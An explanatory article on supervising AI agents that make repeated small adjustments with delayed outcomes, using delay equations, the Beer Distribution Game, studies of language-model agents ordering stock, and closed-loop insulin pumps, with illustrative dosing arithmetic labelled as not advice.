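# Oversight of AI agents that make repeated small adjustments with delayed feedback

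## Agents that adjust in small steps, and why they are hard to supervise

An AI agent is software that acts in pursuit of a goal, with some freedom in how it does so. Some agents only adjust a single setting, such as an insulin dose, a shop's price, the size of an order or the speed of a machine. They change it by a small amount, take a new reading, and change it again. The results of each change appear hours, weeks or months later, after the agent has already made many more. Engineers have long worked with machines that correct themselves using delayed information, but supervising these agents is partly a new problem because organisations now hand such decisions to software that learns and plans.

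Four features distinguish these agents. The agent repeatedly makes decisions about the same setting, such as a dose, price or order. Each adjustment, meaning one change to that setting, is minor on its own. The outcome delay, meaning the time before anyone can observe an adjustment's effect, is longer than the time between adjustments. The effects also overlap, so any one reading reflects several past adjustments.

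Because feedback is delayed, the effects of successive adjustments overlap. The number of overlapping adjustments is roughly the delay divided by the time between adjustments. If an agent reprices a product every week and customers take eight weeks to respond fully, about eight price changes are still taking effect at any moment. The consequences that have not yet appeared are the agent's effects in progress, like insulin still acting under the skin or goods that a shop has ordered but not received.

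### The feedback loop

Control engineers describe such systems as loops. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook, defines feedback as connected systems influencing each other, and describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. For supervision, it helps to add the target and the outcome, so that the loop runs from target to measurement, decision, action and outcome, then back to measurement.

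The target is the condition the agent should reach or hold, such as a glucose range or a profit margin, and a person usually sets it. The measurement is a reading of the current state. In the decision, the agent compares the measurement with the target and chooses a correction. Its gain is the size of the correction it makes for a given error. The action carries out the correction, for example by delivering insulin from a pump or changing the price on a website. The outcome is what then happens in the world, whether or not an instrument detects it. The next measurement captures part of that outcome, and the cycle starts again.

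The agent responds only to what it measures. This is often a proxy, meaning a quick reading used in place of the slow outcome that people care about. Within that limit, a feedback loop is very useful because it corrects for disturbances that nobody foresaw. It can also become unstable, and delayed feedback makes that more likely.

Agents built on large language models fit the same description. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the model on its own as open-loop, meaning that it does not receive the results of its actions. The harness, the software around the model, provides that feedback by passing observations from the environment back to it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model ran a building's heating and ventilation. At each time step, the model received the objective, some worked examples and the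 current sensor readings as text, and responded with an action such as a new thermostat or fan setting. It did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards.

Language models are slow, though, which limits how quickly the whole loop can react. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) avoids this by having the model pick a configuration once per request, while a fast conventional controller under it does the step-by-step work. As a result, the model gets its feedback late, as the measured outcome of a whole run with no score for each step.

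### Three kinds of delay

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) distinguishes three delays in the loop. Execution delay is the time before an action takes effect, observation delay is the time before anyone measures the effect on the state of the world, and reward delay is the time before anyone learns whether the effect was good. The treatment of type 1 diabetes, in which the body has lost the cells that make insulin, has a clear example of each.

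Rapid-acting insulin starts to work roughly 5 to 20 minutes after an injection, peaks after 1 to 3 hours and lasts 3 to 5 hours, according to *From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands*. Measurement adds a shorter delay because a continuous glucose monitor reads the fluid between cells under the skin, where glucose generally trails blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, as *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* reports. This lag matters most when glucose is changing quickly, after a meal or during exercise, and can cause automated doses to be mistimed, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*.

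A dose's effect on long-term glucose control takes much longer to assess. The standard blood test for this, HbA1c, estimates average glucose over the previous 8 to 12 weeks. *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the test does not accurately capture fluctuations, so highs and lows can average out to an acceptable result. Because the delay is hours for glucose readings and months for HbA1c, a statement about delay means little unless it names the outcome.

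Liotet treats delays in acting and delays in measuring as equivalent for the agent and additive, so a ten-minute delay in the pump has the same effect as a ten-minute delay in the sensor. According to the thesis, all an agent can usefully know under such a delay is the last state it observed and every action since then whose result it has not yet seen. This is a precise description of the effects in progress, and a supervisor needs it too. A glucose reading of 180 mg/dL calls for one response if no insulin is active and a different one if most of the effect of the last two hours' corrections is still to come.

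A late reward affects the agent and its supervisor differently. According to Liotet, it usually slows the agent's learning without changing its final performance. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), which studies delays among several learning agents, leaves it out. That is reasonable for software that can practise over many runs, but a patient gets only one. The supervisor's job is largely to judge whether the adjustments were good, so a late reward is probably the most damaging delay for oversight.

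### What falls inside the definition

When an agent is about to wire a large sum or delete a database, the risk lies in that one action, and a person can review it beforehand. Much of the guidance on agents deals with actions like these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user has defined. A price rise of one per cent is low-stakes, easy to undo and similar to last week's, so it would require approval only if it crossed a boundary the user had defined.

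An agent that gets immediate feedback is easier to supervise, even if it works in small repeated steps. Software that tunes a database may change its settings thousands of times, but it can time the next query within a second. It can then reverse a bad change before making another, so errors don't build up unnoticed.

An ordinary thermostat is a borderline case. It adjusts the heating repeatedly, and the room responds late because radiators take time to warm up and stay warm after the boiler stops. But anyone in the room can feel within the hour whether the temperature is right, so there is little to supervise. An agent controlling the same hardware to meet a target for the year's energy bill would be harder to supervise, because the full result isn't known until the end of the year.

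An agent that reprices a shop's goods every week meets all of these conditions. Customers notice a new price when they next happen to shop, competitors respond on their own schedules, and the quarterly margin reflects the combined effects of about thirteen rounds of changes. Even an agent that acts only once a week can be as hard to judge as one that acts every few minutes, if its outcomes arrive late enough.

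An agent that edits one file once is outside this category, because it makes a single change that a person can read and test straight away. The tests may not reveal everything the change does. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) observes that even active developers of a complex system often do not understand the effects of a code change. But after a single edit, there are no later edits whose effects could overlap with those of the first. An agent that edited the same configuration file every night for a year to cut running costs would belong in the category.

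### Oversight, control and where the person stands

Oversight of an agent means watching what it does, reviewing the results, and correcting it when something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Oversight differs from direct control, in which a nurse, for example, sets each dose instead of checking on a pump that sets its own doses.

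Writers differ on where control ends and oversight begins. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for operational measures that are applied before or during operation and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that belong to governance or come after the fact, and that serve mostly to detect failures, repair them and discourage future ones. By these definitions, a person who approves every action is exercising control. A wider usage counts approval as a form of oversight, which has the advantage of covering all the human roles with one word. But the narrower usage makes it clearer that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. For example, a manager who finds out in March that prices have been wrong since January still needs a way to change them.

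Fixed limits are one such control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of medical infusion pumps, which have set dose ranges and also run under continuous human monitoring. An adjusting agent's permitted range is the limits within which it may act without asking anyone. An intervention point is a condition or moment at which a person approves or reviews the agent's actions, takes over from it, or stops it.

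A person can supervise the loop in three ways. Someone in the loop approves each action before the agent takes it. Someone on the loop watches the agent run and steps in when necessary. Someone after the loop reads reports and logs once the agent has acted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws a related distinction between real-time, continuous and retrospective oversight, and suggests that agents may need all three. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) add steering, their term for setting the agent's limits, permissions and instructions before it starts.

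*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position comes with different information, a different delay and a different workload. Approving every adjustment of an insulin system that acts every five minutes would mean 288 requests a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls approval of each action impossible once chains of actions grow long. People who face constant requests also tend to stop reading them. A weekly pricing agent would need far fewer approvals, and a manager would have time to study every change. But the manager would be studying a proposed price and last week's sales, before there is any sign of the new price's effect.

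The person on the loop sees the effects of several adjustments mixed together, some time after the agent made them. The reader of the quarterly report has the best evidence, but by then there is the least left to change. Manheim and Homewood list speed mismatch, where harm comes faster than a person can understand and react, among the ways supervision fails. Late outcomes cause nearly the opposite problem, because a person may have plenty of time to react but no outcomes yet to react to.

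### Insulin, prices and trades

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems commonly adjust the dose every 5 minutes and forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Outcomes take longer to appear, from hours for some to 8 to 12 weeks for an HbA1c result. Daly (2025), in *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas*, considers the slow action of injected insulin to be still the main limit on full automation.

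Pricing agents set a seller's prices using data on demand, stock and competitors. They may act every few minutes on an online marketplace, or daily or weekly in a chain of shops. Sales respond over days or weeks, and it can take months of data to tell whether a market has settled at a supracompetitive price (one higher than competition would produce).

Trading agents buy and sell securities or currencies, sometimes within thousandths of a second and sometimes by splitting a large order into many small ones over a day. Trades are confirmed almost at once, but their effect on the market and the profit or loss on the position can take minutes to months to appear. Short delays also matter. Liotet cites foreign exchange experiments in which learning agents did worse when they had to work with a delay.

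An insulin-dosing system that acts every 5 minutes makes 12 to 36 further adjustments before the insulin from one dose reaches its peak, and roughly 16,000 to 24,000 over the weeks that a single HbA1c result covers. A supervisor who examined one of those adjustments would most likely find a sensible response to the reading at the time. Passi and Singh warn that small early failures can compound as an agent works, until they are expensive or beyond repair. When outcomes arrive late, a supervisor can't see that compounding as it happens. Each action looks harmless while a person could still stop it, and the outcome that would show otherwise comes after many more actions.

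## How delay turns small corrections into large swings

When an agent makes small adjustments, a single wrong one should do little harm. If the next reading shows the mistake and the agent then reverses it, the agent never strays much more than one step from where it should be, and nobody needs to examine the steps one by one.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) uses hammering a nail as an example of correction with immediate feedback. A person hits the nail, looks at it, and hits it again if it still sticks out. The paper then applies the same rule to ordering dinner in a restaurant. A diner who orders whenever they feel hungry will order again each time the waiter passes, because they stay hungry until the food arrives. Soon dinners cover the table, although each order was a reasonable response to hunger.

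The diner places only small orders and does eventually notice the mistake and stop, but this approach relies on an unstated assumption that the result of each step is visible before the next. When that assumption is false, an agent can correct the same error many times, and it faces the same delay when it tries to undo the excess. How bad this gets depends on the gain and the delay, and a one-line equation is enough to work out the relationship.

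### The simplest model of delayed correction

Let v(t) be the deviation from the target at decision t, such as the number of surplus items in a stockroom. The agent's latest reading is d decisions old, and at each decision it removes a fraction k of the deviation in that reading:

v(t+1) = v(t) − k · v(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the whole outcome delay, in measuring and acting together, counted in decisions.

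With no delay, the equation becomes v(t+1) = (1−k) · v(t). A gain of 0.5 halves the deviation each step, and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. A gain of 1.5 overshoots to half the original deviation on the other side, then to a quarter on the first side, and still settles. Each overshoot exceeds the previous error only when the gain is above 2. The argument for small steps therefore holds when feedback is immediate, and the agent can even correct by nearly twice the error without losing control.

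For longer delays, the deviation dies away only if k lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Substituting a solution of the form v(t) = z^t gives z^d · (z−1) = −k, and the deviation shrinks if every solution z has a size below 1. At the upper limit for k, one solution has a size of exactly 1, so the deviation keeps swinging at a constant size. That solution can be written as z = e^(iθ), a rotation by an angle θ at each decision. The size of z−1 is then 2sin(θ/2), which must equal k. The angles on the two sides must also match, so dθ + θ/2 + π/2 = π, and θ = π/(2d+1). Putting this angle into k = 2sin(θ/2) gives the limit. One full swing at the limit takes 2π/θ = 4d+2 decisions.

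An agent can stay below this limit and still overshoot several times before settling. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter condition, k ≤ d^d/(d+1)^(d+1). If a technical requirement is also met, this condition guarantees stability even when the gain and delay vary between decisions, as long as neither exceeds its stated maximum. When both are constant, this bound is also the largest gain that returns the deviation to zero without overshooting.

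| Delay d, in decisions | Greatest stable gain | Greatest gain without overshoot | Length of a swing at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 decisions |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 decisions |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 decisions |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 decisions |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 42 decisions |

With a delay of ten decisions, an agent that corrects only a fifth of the error it sees is already unstable, though most people would call that correction cautious.

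The next table follows three agents with a delay of two decisions. Each starts on target, and at decision 0 a shock pushes the system 100 units above it.

| Decision | Deviation, gain 0.14 | Deviation, gain 0.3 | Deviation, gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 86 | 70 | 20 |
| 4 | 72 | 40 | −60 |
| 5 | 58 | 10 | −140 |
| 6 | 46 | −11 | −156 |
| 8 | 28 | −26 | 4 |
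| 10 | 16 | −16 | 215 |
| 12 | 9 | −1 | 109 |
| 15 | 4 | 6 | −320 |
| 20 | 1 | −1 | 455 |

The agent with a gain of 0.8 would have settled almost immediately if its readings had been up to date. Because they are delayed, it removes 80 units three times before its readings improve, and by then the system is far below the target. Each later swing is roughly 1.4 times as large as the last. Yet no adjustment exceeds 80% of the deviation the agent reads, and a reviewer who looked at decision 8 would find the system almost exactly on target.

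Real systems are more complicated than this. Some drift back towards the target by themselves and so tolerate a higher gain, while others keep moving away from it and tolerate less. Effects usually build up gradually instead of arriving all at once, and physical limits stop the swings from growing forever. The exact limits on gain therefore aren't reliable for a pump or a shop, but the general pattern still applies. When the delay is long, the safe gain is roughly 1.6 divided by the delay, so doubling the delay halves the safe gain.

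### Deciding more often requires smaller steps

Checking more often can make an agent less stable, because d is measured in decisions, not hours. If an effect takes ten hours to become visible, an agent that decides every five hours has a delay of two decisions and a greatest stable gain of 0.618. For an agent that decides every two hours, the delay is five decisions and the limit falls to 0.285. For one that decides hourly, the delay is ten decisions and the limit is 0.149.

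An agent with a gain of 0.25 is therefore stable on the five-hour and two-hour schedules but unstable on the hourly one. The agent makes each decision the same way on all three schedules, and an organisation might well switch to hourly decisions believing that closer attention reduces risk.

The faster schedule also doesn't allow much faster correction. Dividing each limit by the interval between decisions gives about 0.12 per hour on the slowest schedule and 0.15 on the fastest. Deciding more often lets an agent respond a little sooner when a new disturbance shows up in the readings. But the readings don't arrive any sooner, so an agent that decides five times as often has to take steps about a fifth of the size.

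### Ways to restore stability

The most direct remedy is to lower the gain, which is the fraction of the visible error that the agent corrects at each decision. This requires only a cautious estimate of the system's longest delay, but it makes correction slow. At a delay of ten decisions, an agent that must not overshoot can remove only about 3.5% of the visible error each time, and it responds just as weakly to a real emergency.

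Waiting between adjustments is less obvious and often better. The agent makes one adjustment, then holds the setting until the full effect has appeared, which takes d+1 decisions. Because it sees the result of each adjustment before making the next, the looser limits for immediate feedback apply again, and it can correct most of the error at once. However, it doesn't respond to anything new that happens while it waits.

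An agent can avoid both problems by estimating how much its recent adjustments have yet to change the latest reading, then correcting only the remainder. For example, the unstable agent in the table, which has a gain of 0.8, receives the reading of 100 at decision 2 and removes 80. At decision 3 the reading is still 100, but the agent has since logged the removal of 80, so it treats the deviation as 20 and removes 16. The deviation falls from 100 to 20, then 4, then 0.8. If the agent accounts for these pending effects perfectly, the greatest stable gain returns to 2, whatever the delay. Automated insulin systems similarly subtract the effect of insulin that is still acting.

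Subtraction is harder when effects build up gradually or when the system has dynamics of its own. In the 1950s, the engineer Otto Smith described a general method for these cases, now known as the Smith predictor. The controller runs two copies of a mathematical model of the system. The first leaves out the delay and predicts the system's current state from everything the controller has done. The second includes the delay and predicts the current sensor reading. The controller subtracts the second prediction from the real reading, adds the difference to the first prediction, and acts on the result. If the model is perfect, the difference comes only from outside disturbances and the controller behaves as if it had no delay, though it still can't respond to a disturbance until the sensor registers it.

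The model is never perfect, and underestimating the strength of adjustments is much riskier than overestimating it. Suppose the predictor in the simple system above corrects the whole estimated error each time. If adjustments are 50% stronger than the model assumes, the error changes sign and halves in each round, so the system still settles. If they are twice as strong as assumed, the error swings back and forth indefinitely, and if they are stronger still, the swings grow. If adjustments are weaker than assumed, the system only settles more slowly.

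Errors in timing are worse. Suppose the model assumes a delay of two decisions, but the true delay is three. The agent counts its correction as pending for only two decisions. After that, the reading still shows the old error, so the agent corrects it again. At full gain, misjudging the delay by even one decision in either direction keeps the system from ever settling. Halving the gain makes the swings in this example die out. A predictor therefore works best with a lower gain than a perfect model would allow, especially where delivery times or reaction times vary.

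### What people do in the Beer Game

The Beer Distribution Game provides the best-known experimental evidence on whether people allow for the effects of their earlier actions that are still to come. MIT developed the game as a teaching exercise, and people had been playing it for nearly three decades when Sterman analysed it in a 1989 paper in *Management Science*.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much beer to order from the next stage up, or how much to brew. Goods take at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of unfilled orders costs $1.00. The players are not allowed to communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The only disturbance to the system comes in week 5, when demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there.

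Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which covered 44 players, among them students and senior executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, given the same limited information. Orders and stock swung with an average period of 21 weeks. The swings also grew from stage to stage, so a rise of four cases a week in customer demand led to a peak of 32 at the average factory. Operations researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

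To find the cause, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions. Under the rule, a player orders what they expect to sell, plus a fraction α of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. Before applying α, they may subtract a fraction β of the goods already on order from that gap. Here α is the gain, and β is the share of effects in progress that the player counts. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in orders, and β was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order.

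A player with a β of zero who forecasts sales correctly follows the delay equation exactly. One factory manager, on a team called Grizzly, came close to this case, with an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. Goods took three weeks to arrive, which is a delay of two or three decisions, depending on how one counts. In the simple model, the greatest stable gain is 0.618 for a delay of two decisions and 0.445 for three, so this manager's α was above the limit either way. The factory's orders climbed to 50 cases a week, and it ended up with 69 cases in stock and few buyers.

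The Suds team's factory manager faced a more erratic distributor than Grizzly's did, with orders that peaked at 50 cases rather than 20. But the Suds manager counted everything on order and corrected 35% of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung less than the ones it received. The best settings Sterman found by simulation were an α of 1 and a β of 1, so correcting the whole gap at once works best as long as the gap accounts for everything on order.

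Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise and fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. Someone reviewing an agent's log could make the same mistake. Every large order follows a real shortage, so the shortages look like the cause, although earlier orders produced them. Sterman points out that even with a perfect forecast, a manager who ignores goods on order would still order too much.

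The bullwhip effect persisted even when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the usual operational causes and told every player the distribution of demand. Sterman is more cautious about real firms, finding it hard to believe that managers forget their own orders. The likelier problem, in Sterman's view, is that the goods on order are spread across competing firms, none of which can see the total. Several AI agents could overshoot together in the same way, even if each kept perfect count of its own adjustments.

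### AI agents in the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models. Each agent ran one stage and placed one order a week for 25 weeks, with the same jump in demand that Sterman used. The researchers repeated each setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 groups at Georgia Tech, who had played under the same conditions.

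The agents did well on average. Without any special preparation, Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut total costs by 77% relative to the students, and GPT-5 mini cut them by 33%. With better instructions, shared information and spending limits, the best setup cut costs by 80%. Older models did far worse, and some had costs roughly double the students'. A firm that looked only at averages might conclude that delay was no longer a problem for recent models.

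The variation between runs suggests the opposite. The worst run cost about twice the average, even though demand, instructions and starting conditions were identical in every run.

| Agents at all four stages | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
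| Qwen-3 4B after reinforcement learning | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". Language models give somewhat different answers to the same question, so two identical runs soon contain slightly different orders. These change later stock levels and backlogs, which change later orders. The variation between runs grows from the retailer up to the factory, and at any one stage it tends to grow from week to week. The variation appeared even when customer demand stayed at four cases throughout, so the agents' own decisions must have produced it. A supervisor can therefore learn little about the next run from one good trial.

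The researchers had the model answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs still varied widely. This method should have helped if the only problem were random variation in the answers. The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and tend to overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on order. The delay equation suggests why using the most common answer fails in such a case. If most of the answers correct too strongly, the most common one does too, and the loop then amplifies whatever small differences remain.

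More deliberation does not reliably lower costs. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run the retailer while fixed rules ran the other stages. Letting several instances of a model discuss each order produced the lowest cost of the nine methods tested with DeepSeek-V3, about 19,400, but the highest with GPT-4.1, about 54,700. Some of this cost probably came from the other stages, whose rules corrected the full stock shortfall every week and ignored goods on order. The simple model predicts that these rules would be unstable with any retailer.

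A budget limit blocks an agent's largest mistakes without changing its reasoning. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget for all its orders combined and rejected any order that would exceed it. Average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. With the 22% saving, the run-to-run spread fell from 26% to 12% and the highest cost fell by 45%. In that experiment, the limit was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance but a real firm would not. They acknowledge that a loose limit offers little protection, while a tight one can block a justified response to a surge in demand.

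Reinforcement learning changes the ordering policy itself. Qwen-3 4B played many simulated games with random demand, and training made the decisions from the lower-cost games in each batch more likely. Each order was scored by the costs from that week to the end of the game, so its delayed effects counted. Average cost fell by 40%, the spread halved, and no order at any stage reached 100 cases.

When the researchers trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the result was worse than no training. Training succeeded when a single model learned from all four stages. This model did best when the researchers scored each order on its own stage's costs, as they had with the separate models, so the pooled experience seems to have mattered more than a shared goal. Separate firms that each train an agent on their own data would not have that pooled experience.

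Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, describing DeepSeek and GPT agents as much steadier than people. They ran the game 32 times per setup for 20 weeks, with customer demand varying randomly between zero and eight cases. Mean order variance was between 29 and 58 for the agents, against 1,148 and 8,434 for two groups of human players. However, a few human teams with extremely variable orders account for most of that gap. The medians are much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people.

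Jiang and colleagues also compare the agents' orders with people's, whereas Long and colleagues compare an agent's orders with its own in an identical run. An agent can be steadier than most people and still too erratic to run unsupervised. Jiang and colleagues also found the bullwhip effect in every team of agents. Upgrading a single agent upstream of the retailer to a stronger reasoning model lowered costs at that stage but made orders swing more and raised the chain's total cost.

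The evidence on sharing information is mixed. Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the stock and backlogs of all four stages, and the swings shrank. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the bullwhip effect in all five models they tested. Sharing information reduced it, although GPT-4o began copying its partners' orders. But Long and colleagues found that sharing data on stock and goods on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, while sharing data on current customer demand helped every model. The right data to share probably depends on the model, so an organisation would need to test which data help.

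Agents may gain more from knowing what their partners are likely to do next. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), each agent told its neighbours how its order would change if conditions did, for example by 15 units if demand rose by 10%. Total costs were 41.8% lower than when agents shared only their orders and reasons, and the chain settled in three or four rounds instead of ten or more. These results come from three to five runs per setup with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

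Jiang and colleagues fitted a version of Sterman's rule to the agents' orders and found that every team gave too little weight to goods on order, including the teams with the strongest models and full information. They also ran a fixed formula that subtracts incoming shipments from each order, and it showed no significant bullwhip effect and no significant neglect of goods on order. This comparison may be the most useful result for oversight, though they treat it as a side issue and count the formula's results against it because they wanted to imitate people. A firm that wants steady orders could let such a formula set the quantities while a language model handles the exceptions. Before the season's costs are known, the firm could also fit Sterman's rule to its own agent's order log to estimate the agent's gain and the share of goods on order that the agent counts.

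## Closed-loop insulin delivery

Automated insulin systems subtract insulin that has not finished acting, just as the formula that kept orders steady in the Beer Game subtracted goods already on their way. Since the first approval in 2016, researchers have tested these systems in many randomised trials, so this field has better evidence than most on what engineering can do about delay. The problems that remain are also well documented.

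The control algorithm that links the glucose sensor to the pump runs on the pump or on a phone. The pump delivers insulin in two ways. Basal insulin is a slow background supply that the body needs even without food. A bolus is a larger dose given at once to cover a meal or correct a high reading.

### One five-minute cycle

The sensor sends a glucose reading about every five minutes. The algorithm combines this reading with earlier ones and with its record of the insulin delivered so far. Most systems then forecast glucose and compare the forecast with a target. If the forecast is too high, the algorithm raises the basal rate or, on some systems, adds a small correction bolus. If it is too low, the algorithm cuts or suspends delivery. Suspending delivery works slowly because the algorithm can't remove insulin already under the skin.

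The pump pushes the dose through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends just under the skin. The insulin seeps into the blood from there and keeps acting for hours, while the algorithm makes dozens more adjustments.

Systems differ a good deal within this common cycle, as a July 2026 comparison by ADCES, the US association of diabetes educators, makes clear.

| System | Basis for each basal adjustment | Automatic correction boluses | When sensor data stop |
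|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Recent glucose trend | Up to every 5 minutes, above 120 mg/dL | Steady basal rate from the algorithm, then manual mode unless the user enters a blood reading in time |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | 30-minute forecast | At most one an hour, if the forecast is above 180 mg/dL | Programmed basal rates after 20 minutes |
| Omnipod 5 | 60-minute forecast | None | Steady basal rate from the algorithm after 20 minutes |
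| twiist | 6-hour forecast | None | Programmed basal rates within 30 minutes |
| iLet | Recent trend and learned daily patterns | Up to every 5 minutes, above the target | Automated dosing from finger-prick readings for up to 72 hours, then no insulin |

### How the controller chooses a dose

Most of the algorithms belong to one of three families, according to *Closed-loop therapy*: proportional-integral-derivative control, model predictive control and fuzzy logic.

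A proportional-integral-derivative controller adds up three terms to set the insulin dose. The proportional term grows with the gap between glucose and the target, the integral term with the size and duration of that gap, and the derivative term with how fast glucose is rising. The integral term lets the controller find a person's basal insulin needs without being given them beforehand. But it keeps growing after a meal before earlier insulin has taken effect, which leads to an overdose unless something limits it. The MiniMed 670G, approved in 2016, used this kind of controller with added insulin feedback, as *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports. Insulin feedback lowers the dose as the estimated amount of insulin in the body rises.

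A model predictive controller contains a mathematical model of how insulin changes glucose. At each cycle, it predicts glucose for many possible sequences of future doses and picks the sequence with the best predicted result. It delivers only the first dose, then repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. Each calculation includes insulin already delivered in its starting point, so the predictions account for it. How well the controller works depends on how closely the model fits the person, whose response to insulin changes with sleep, illness and exercise.

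Fuzzy and other rule-based controllers encode rules that a clinician might use, such as giving more insulin when glucose is high and rising fast. In fuzzy logic, a reading can count as partly high, so the dose changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. OpenAPS, a free algorithm that people with diabetes developed before commercial systems existed, also uses explicit rules that anyone can read. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026, *Fully closed-loop systems*), so neither the user nor the clinician can trace why the pump gave a particular dose.

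Fixed limits set the permitted range for every family of algorithm. Omnipod 5 can raise basal delivery to at most 400% of its usual rate. The twiist system stops at a programmed maximum rate, which ADCES recommends setting at five times the highest basal rate. An algorithm that stays at its limit can still deliver a lot of insulin. With a usual rate of one unit an hour, four hours at 400% would deliver 12 units more than normal. Some systems therefore also react to time spent at a limit. Omnipod 5 responds to prolonged maximum delivery with an alarm that prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause, and the MiniMed 780G may fall back to a steady basal rate.

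### Counting insulin that is still acting

Clinicians call insulin that has not yet taken effect "insulin on board" or "active insulin." The following numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not dosing advice.

Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. The person eats nothing, and a controller decides on a dose every hour. Glucose needs to fall by 140 mg/dL, so the correct total dose is 140 ÷ 50, or 2.8 units.

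| Hour | Glucose if the controller ignores active insulin | Dose | Glucose if it subtracts active insulin | Active insulin | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 2.8 | 250 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 215 | 2.1 | 215 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 154 | 0.875 | 180 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 82 | 0 | 145 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

After one hour, a quarter of the first dose has acted and glucose has fallen by 35, to 215. A controller that uses only this reading gives another 2.1 units, and an hour later another 0.875. The total is 5.775 units, about twice what was needed. The 9 in the last row is only a calculated value, because in practice the person would have to eat, or would need help, well before glucose fell that low.

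At hour 3, the person needs carbohydrate at once, because 2.4 units of insulin are still active, enough to lower glucose by another 120 mg/dL. This is the hardest moment for a supervisor because glucose is at a healthy 82 mg/dL and the controller has stopped dosing.

When the controller subtracts active insulin, the second dose is 2.1 − 2.1, or zero, as are all later doses, and glucose settles at 110. The same subtraction limits users' manual corrections. *Automated insulin delivery* (Sherr, Heinemann and colleagues, 2022), a consensus report by European and American diabetes associations, advises clinicians to explain this in advance, because new users may be frustrated when the pump offers less insulin than they expect.

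The subtraction is accurate only if the assumed duration of action is correct. If the controller assumed two hours when the true figure was four, it would give 0.7 units at hour 1 and 0.875 at hour 2. The total would be 4.375 units, 56% too much. On the MiniMed 780G, active insulin time is one of only two settings that affect automated dosing, and ADCES lists two hours as the most aggressive choice. With a shorter setting, the pump counts earlier insulin as used up sooner, so it delivers more.

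### Why most systems still ask about meals

Nearly all of these systems are hybrids that handle basal insulin and perhaps corrections, while the user handles meals. Sherr and colleagues attribute this design to the sensor's lag and insulin's slow absorption. Food often acts faster than insulin, so the insulin should already be working when the sensor registers the rise in glucose. ADCES advises users of most systems to take their meal bolus 10 to 15 minutes before eating.

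A meal announcement gives the controller information about the future that no sensor can provide, but it also makes it possible to count the same meal twice. If the user forgets the bolus, the system responds to the rising glucose with extra insulin. If the user then remembers and enters the whole meal, the full bolus adds to the insulin already delivered, and glucose can fall too low. Sherr and colleagues suggest that some people should reduce a late bolus for this reason.

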